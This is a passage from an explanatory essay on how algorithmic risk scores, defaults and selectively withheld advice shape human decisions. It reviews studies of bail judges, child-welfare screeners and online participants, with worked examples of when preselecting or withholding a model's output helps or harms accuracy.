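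The second comparison covers only defendants near the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. This figure overstates the recommendation's effect because the judge also hears "moderate" instead of "high", and the share of defendants with past felony convictions falls from about 60% to 40% at the cut-off.

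Those differences also existed before the law, when there was no recommendation, so Albright subtracts the earlier gap from the later one and attributes the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation. The table also shows the gap between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Gap in the share of defendants given lenient bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
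|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk compared with high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low risk compared with moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

### Judges who had ignored the scores

The subtraction is valid only if judges used the risk levels as much before the law as after it. But the law also made the levels a mandatory part of the phone call. If some judges had not considered them before, part of the 6.2 points could come from those judges hearing the prediction for the first time.

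Albright uses the gap between low-risk and moderate-risk cases to estimate how many judges this affected. Both groups received the same recommendation after the law, so this gap reflects only the influence of the label. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio of the two suggests that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law required it.

The remaining 20% of cases make the estimate for the recommendation too high by a fifth of the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". That effect is at most 8.1 points, which is the earlier gap of 6.5 divided by 0.8. The corrected estimate is:

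effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the label

Just above the cut-off, 16% of defendants received lenient bail, meaning they avoided money bail. The recommendation would raise that share by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, to about 21% or 22%, which is a relative increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

The range understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the sampling error in the 80% figure. The estimates from before the law are noisy, and the two-point change in the gap between low and moderate risk could be chance. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because under the same assumptions the lower end of the range stays above zero as long as judges had used the risk levels in just over half of all cases.

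Albright also looked at defendants arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of 0. Judges could tell that these people were low risk without hearing a label, so making the label mandatory should have given them little new information. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper. An undated abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, reports the same 30–40% but describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions". This broader explanation seems better supported than blame alone, because judges also had to give a reason when they overrode the recommendation, and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature's opinion.

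The recommendation may also have affected decisions by giving judges information. From a label such as "moderate", a judge can learn that one defendant is riskier than another, but not how likely either is to miss court. Some judges could have inferred from the recommendation that moderate risk was lower than they had thought.

Albright cites two other studies that found large effects of official recommendations. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied cases in which sentencing guidelines were miscalculated, making the recommended sentence too high or too low, and found that these errors affected the sentences judges gave. Hausman found that American immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

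### A default that judges usually overrule

Megan Stevenson studied the same law earlier, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), and found that the median judge overruled the recommended default about two thirds of the time. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a default can change many decisions even if judges overrule it most of the time.

Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail. That share rose by 15 percentage points to 46%, so judges still overruled the recommendation in 54% of these cases. For defendants with a score of 13, lenient bail rose from 18% to about 28%, so judges overruled the recommendation about 72% of the time. Stevenson's figure is for the median judge, not the average case, so these numbers need not match it exactly.

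Raji and Liu's measure of responsiveness supports the same point. Without the recommendation, judges would have set money bail for 69% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation changed their decision for 15 of those 69 percentage points, or about 22% of the defendants who would otherwise have faced money bail.

A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that a default is harmless. Albright cites a healthcare algorithm that researchers found to be racially biased. Its developer replied that the algorithm's recommendation was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients. Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information and usually rejected the recommendations they received, but those recommendations still changed thousands of decisions.

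Stevenson found that Kentucky's law only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, and that its effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased. Someone who thinks Kentucky jailed too many people before trial might accept those increases, but the default did not make judges better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

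### Judges facing election

If blame affects how judges use recommendations, its effect should be strongest just before an election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

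This fits the theory that rejecting a warning exposes a judge to blame. But judges may also become stricter before an election whatever the software recommends, because voters notice crimes by released defendants more than unnecessary detention. A clearer test would be whether the same judges follow more recommendations to release people. If they do, they are probably relying on the recommendation to protect them from blame, but if they release fewer people despite it, they are probably trying to look tough.

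The additional agreement did not noticeably improve the decisions, as misconduct by released defendants changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively.

### Good and bad overrides

To know whether discouraging overrides would help, a court needs to know how good its judges' overrides are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

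Judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The recommendation still seemed to matter, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The displayed score also changed at that point, so the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

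A simple theory of blame doesn't easily explain the 54% figure. Releasing someone against the software's advice should be the override that most endangers a judge's reputation, but these judges did it more than half the time. Perhaps they thought the algorithm recommended detention too readily. They were also legally supposed to release most defendants, which may have given them some protection from blame.

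A judge can override an algorithm because she wants to detain more or fewer people, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Angelova and colleagues separate these reasons by holding the release rate constant. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare the misconduct of those 80 with the misconduct expected if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only because she prefers a different release rate would match the algorithm on this test.

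Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers could estimate this because the city assigned cases from the same time and place of arrest to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when almost all of them are free. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if all such defendants were released.

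On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at each judge's existing release rate. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues report the same main findings in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

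The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate would not have shown whether she was in the best tenth. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race.

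The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The vivid example may have led them to overestimate the risk, or they may have feared being responsible for a similar crime. Albright notes that this reaction would fit a theory based on the consequences of errors.

In this city, a rule that discouraged all overrides would probably have reduced misconduct if judges had kept their release rates the same. But it would also have discouraged the useful overrides made by the best judges. Requiring judges to give a reason might discourage overrides more selectively, because a judge can more easily defend an override based on untreated addiction than one based on race. That advantage would disappear if "flight risk" were a sufficient reason, as in Kentucky.

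### Wrong scores in child welfare

Overriding the model took more effort for staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, than for Kentucky's judges. The staff used a model's risk scores to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For some high scores, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied software that displayed wrong scores for some reports because of a technical fault. It compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the model when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

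This was a rare opportunity to study errors in real decisions. Unlike participants in most laboratory experiments, the staff knew what the caller had said and could look at the family's records, so they could notice that a score didn't fit the case without knowing that the software was faulty. They might have more trouble with a model that worked as intended but gave an unusual family the wrong score, because the records might give no sign of a mistake.

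Staff corrected many of the errors despite the approval rule, but the rule may have stopped them from correcting others. To find out, the county would have had to require approval for some reports but not for others with similar scores, then compare how often staff rejected wrong scores and right ones in each group.

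## Choosing which output to preselect and when to show none

Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override some of its model's high scores, but not all. Designers can likewise preselect the model's answer in some cases and leave the form blank in others.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a default helps. Suppose a share s of users keep the default whatever the case, the model is right with probability a, and users who choose for themselves are right with probability h. Then:

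accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Suppose 30% of users keep the default and the rest are right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 73% with a model that is right 80% of the time and 67% with one that is right 60% of the time. If all users would be right 70% of the time on a blank form, the better model's default raises accuracy and the worse model's default lowers it. When more users keep the default, the gain or loss is larger, but the share who keep it doesn't determine whether the default helps or harms.

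The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. A model that is right more often than its users could still do more harm if it made more of the worst mistakes. The formula also doesn't account for users who spot the model's mistakes. If people keep the default only when they have no firm view, a and h should both describe those cases. Users are probably less accurate than usual in them, so a default could help even if the model were less accurate than its users overall.

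### The personal cost of disagreeing

The formula treats keeping the default as a fixed habit, but *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) treats it as a choice. The judge in its model weighs probabilities correctly but suffers an extra cost if she rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. That cost could be an audit or public criticism, or it could come from loss aversion if she measures her losses against what the recommended action would have brought.

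Without the extra cost, she compares two expected harms:

expected harm of release = p × R

expected harm of jail = (1 − p) × J

p is the judge's estimate, after reading both the file and the recommendation, of the chance that the defendant will break the terms of release. R is the harm of releasing someone who breaks the terms, and J is the harm of jailing someone who would have kept them. The judge does the least expected harm by releasing defendants when p is at most J / (J + R).

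When the software recommends jail, an extra cost D makes release look worse to her:

her expected cost of release = p × (R + D)

Suppose R is 6, J is 4 and D is 6, and she puts a defendant's risk at 30%.

| | Release | Jail | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra cost | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | Release |
| With the extra cost | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | Jail |

The extra loss falls on the judge and does not change the harm to the defendant or the public, so her decision to jail him raises the expected harm from 1.8 to 2.8. The extra loss also lowers the highest risk at which she will release anyone from 40% to 25%. She had already used the recommendation as evidence when she estimated his risk at 30%, so in effect she counts it twice. Her knowledge of the defendant and the software then has less influence on the decision than it should.

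A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If jailing someone against the software's advice adds a penalty of 4, a judge will release defendants with a risk of up to 57%. The model implies these added penalties of 6 and 4 for someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that judges are usually blamed less for an unnecessary jailing, which rarely comes to light.

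They also consider a flat penalty for every departure, such as having to type a reason, which applies even when the judge turns out to be right. In the example, a flat penalty of 1.5 would also lower her limit to 25%. But a large enough flat penalty could make her follow a recommendation that she knows is wrong. The prospect of blame for an error can't do that, because someone who is certain of being right expects no blame.

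In the model, the extra penalty matters most in uncertain cases, and it can make a recommendation worse than none. This happens if the judge is so afraid to disagree that she copies an algorithm with much less information than she has. The result depends on the judge and the designer agreeing about R and J. If the judge is already too strict, pressure to follow a lenient recommendation could improve her decisions, as Kentucky's legislature seems to have hoped.

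### Recommending less often, or not at all

If judges are too reluctant to overrule a recommendation of jail, one remedy is for the software to recommend jail for fewer defendants than it otherwise would. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this helps only when the reluctance is small and under several technical assumptions.

Another remedy is to show a neutral output, such as "don't know", in borderline cases. The judge then learns that the case is close, which she couldn't learn from an output of "jail" or "release", and she has no recommendation to go against.

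The problem is harder when the software shows a risk score, because the judge may read a high score as a recommendation to jail. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle of the range. In their example, the judge and the model each have one independent clue, scored from 0 to 1, and the defendant's risk is the average of the two. They assume that jailing someone who would have kept the terms of release is as harmful as releasing someone who breaks them. The table gives error rates calculated from this example, with a failed release weighted twice as heavily after a score above 50%.

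| What the judge sees | Errors without the extra cost | Errors with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Every score | 33.3% | 34.9% |
| Only scores below 40% or above 60% | 33.6% | 34.0% |

Withholding the middle scores, which cover 40% of defendants, recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost to the extra penalty the judge feels. But the total loss is only about 1.5 percentage points, and the judge does better when she sees every score than when she sees none. If she felt no extra penalty, hiding scores would slightly increase her errors. A court would therefore need evidence that its judges follow the scores too closely before hiding any.

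### A policy that learns when to advise

A designer could also use data to find out when advice is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, started with data from Green and Chen's Update condition, where people answered before they saw the model's prediction. They found that people's first answers were at least as accurate as the model in 66% of cases. The first answer was more accurate in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, people made it worse after seeing the prediction.

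Noti and Chen took 6,250 risk estimates that 250 people had made without help. They labelled each one "advise" if the bail model's prediction was closer than the person's estimate to what the defendant did, and "don't advise" otherwise. About a third of the labels were "advise". They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the label from the defendant's details, the model's prediction and the person's estimate. For a new case, this advising policy compares the person's estimate with the model's prediction to determine whether to show the prediction.

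In a test of the policy, 1,096 online workers each estimated the risk of 50 defendants. Everyone answered first, and the next step depended on their group. The score is one minus the Brier score, as in Green and Chen's experiment. The bail model alone scored about 0.80.

| Group | When participants saw the model's prediction | Cases with advice | Average score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
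| No Advice | Never | 0% | 0.719 | – |
| Random | At random | 25% | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Update | Always | 100% | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Learned | When the policy expected it to help | 37% | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Omniscient | When it was in fact closer to the outcome | 39% | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The Learned group scored significantly higher than the Update group, although it saw the model's prediction in little more than a third of cases. Showing fewer predictions does not by itself explain the difference, because the Random group did worse than the Update group. The Omniscient group shows how much a perfect policy could achieve, but no real policy could match it, because the researchers used the defendants' actual outcomes to decide when to give advice.

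The learned policy also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as high risk. By that standard, the Learned group wrongly classified 23% of the defendants who kept the terms as high risk, compared with 38% in the Update group. But the Learned group missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% in the Update group.

The training labels may explain the change. Suppose a person estimates a 30% chance that a defendant will break the terms, and the model correctly predicts 40%. The model's prediction will be closer to the outcome only if the defendant breaks the terms, which has a 40% chance of happening. The policy gave advice only when this chance was at least 42%, so it should withhold the prediction and leave the person's worse estimate in place. Because most defendants keep the terms, these labels train a policy to withhold advice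 that would raise an estimate. Labels based on expected accuracy across many similar defendants might avoid this.

Participants adopted advice much more often when they received it only sometimes. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They found that within the Random group, people who received less advice were more likely to adopt it. But the software gave no advice when a participant's answer already matched the model's. People who thought like the model therefore received less advice, and thinking like the model may also have made them more willing to accept it.

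The messages also differed between groups. People in the Learned and Omniscient groups read that their estimate was likely to have a high error and that the assistant advised them to improve it. The Random group read only the model's prediction but still adopted it more than twice as often as the Update group, so the warning can't explain the whole gap.

Another drawback of constant advice was that people rarely predicted a risk of zero, which the bail model never did. The Update group predicted zero in 2% of first answers, compared with 11% in the No Advice group. People who predicted zero without advice tended to be more accurate in those cases than in others. The Learned group predicted zero about as often as the No Advice group.

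### Advice for the cases people find hard

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a later experiment by the same two economists that varied both the content of recommendations and when people received them. In it, 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% in sales and 40% in communications. The best possible decisions based on either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

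| Group | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None | None | None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Complementary Triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

The Predictive algorithm made the best recommendations possible for an algorithm acting alone. The Complementary algorithm differed only in recommending "don't hire" for type E applicants, and its users' share of correct decisions was more than five percentage points higher. At least half of type E applicants were good, but only because they included engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire anyway. Fewer than half of the type E applicants for other jobs were good, so "don't hire" was more useful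 advice.

Showing no recommendation had less consistent results. Replacing "hire" with no recommendation for types B and C raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.8% in one pair of groups but lowered it from 81.6% to 80.1% in the other, a drop that could be due to chance. A perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions with Complementary Triage. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that real participants decided erratically when they had no recommendation and coped less well with complicated algorithms.

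The experiment shows a weakness in the formula at the start of this section. The formula uses the model's average accuracy, when it should use the model's accuracy in the cases where it changes someone's answer. For example, a default that is right about every engineer doesn't improve decisions if everyone hires engineers anyway. Participants had a chart of all the applicants and an explanation of the algorithm's rule, so people may use recommendations less well in a real hiring system.

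### Preselecting, showing or asking

A designer can preselect every output, preselect only those above a confidence threshold, show outputs without selecting them, or require an active choice. The formula can compare some of these options. Suppose a model is right in 90% of 60 high-confidence cases and 55% of 40 low-confidence cases. Users are right in 70% of each group, and 30% of them keep whatever default they are shown.

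| Design | Accuracy in confident cases | Accuracy in unsure cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always preselect | 76% | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| Preselect only when confident | 76% | 70% | 73.6% |
| Never preselect | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The best confidence threshold for preselecting an output is the point where the model becomes more accurate than its users, and its confidence may not seem high at that point. If people got only half of the model's low-confidence cases right, preselecting its answer would help there too, as long as it was right more often than they were. To find the threshold, an organisation has to record some judgments that people make without the model and check that the model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. A threshold that works for new staff could be too low for experts.

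Printing the output beside a blank form gives users the same information without preselecting an answer. This seems sensible when users often know something the model doesn't. However, Green and Chen detected no difference in accuracy between printed and pre-filled predictions, so leaving the form blank may change little.

When users must make an active choice, they can't accept a default by doing nothing. In the formula, s falls to zero and accuracy equals h. This works well only if people use their own knowledge well, and the hiring participants without recommendations did not. They were right 69.5% of the time, but would have been right 76% of the time if they had always hired for engineering and sales and never for communications. A required choice also takes time in every case, even when the model is almost certainly right. After hundreds of forms, users might start clicking whatever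 answer is quickest.

The designer must also decide whether to accept "I don't know" as an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. In one experiment, participants could choose whether to see the advice and requested it much less often when money was at stake. In another, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically. Higher stakes made people with advice more willing to say they didn't know, but did not significantly change the effect of the advice.

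Some software sends uncertain cases to someone more experienced. If an officer's "I don't know" would send a case to her supervisor, showing her the model's output first could keep some difficult cases from reaching the supervisor. The software could instead ask whether she is sure before showing the output.

### What users read into silence

When software displays only some scores, users can learn something from a missing one. If a court withholds only scores between 40% and 60%, a judge who knows the rule can infer that the risk is about 50%. This does little harm, because a score near 50% gives her no reason to prefer either decision when both errors are equally bad. But if the software withheld very high scores, a missing score would warn her that the risk was high. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that she might then feel the same pressure as if she had seen the score.

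Silence from a learned advising policy is even easier to misread. The policy gives advice when it predicts that the user will be wrong, so silence seems to mean that her answer is fine. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the policy gave no advice in 63% of cases, and in about a fifth of those the bail model would have been closer to the outcome than the participant's answer. Participants went straight to the next defendant, so they couldn't change their answer in response. A judge who was still deciding could take the silence as approval and stop checking, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce.

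The problem also affects software that highlights facts for a decision-maker instead of giving a recommendation. According to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), the best algorithm for people who also consider why a fact was highlighted is more complex, and it may confuse people who don't consider this.

Users may also fail to notice that the software has made a decision. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that decides when to intervene. Some of its 16 users couldn't tell whether it had decided to stay silent or hadn't acted yet. Seeing a log of its decisions helped them understand this, and all 16 found the record of silent decisions helpful. Such a log makes silence less ambiguous, but it also makes it easier to learn the rule for when the assistant stays silent, so it can't stop people from treating silence as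 information.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond differently to an AI's advice when it sometimes gives none. In a preregistered experiment, 455 participants each made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, then saw "No advice available" for two randomly chosen decisions. Participants always answered before seeing any advice, and the form then reopened with their own answer pre-filled.

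The researchers compared how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it. Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 53.3% in the group that had experienced silence and 38.2% in the group that had received constant advice. Among the others, it was 68.1% after silence and 73.4% after constant advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in silence's effect between the confident participants and the others was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy before the advice did not predict who responded well to silence, so confidence seems to have mattered more than skill.

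Withholding advice some of the time seems to have kept the confident participants from losing interest. Early on, when their first answers were wrong, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates (61% and 57%). Acceptance then rose to 67% in the group that sometimes received no advice and fell to 41% in the group that always received it. These figures come from few answers, but such a decline would matter in a hospital or court where staff see the same software every day.

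Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort. Confident participants reported about 20% less effort in the group where the AI sometimes gave no advice. But the statistical analysis links this reduction to only 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The researchers found no sign that withholding some advice made participants more confident in the rest, which counts against the idea that scarcity makes advice seem more credible.

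All the advice in this experiment was good, so the results can't show whether sometimes withholding advice also makes people accept more bad advice. Advice was also withheld at random, so its absence contained no information about the decision, whatever participants assumed. A real policy would follow a pattern, which people could learn over months of use but not in eight decisions.
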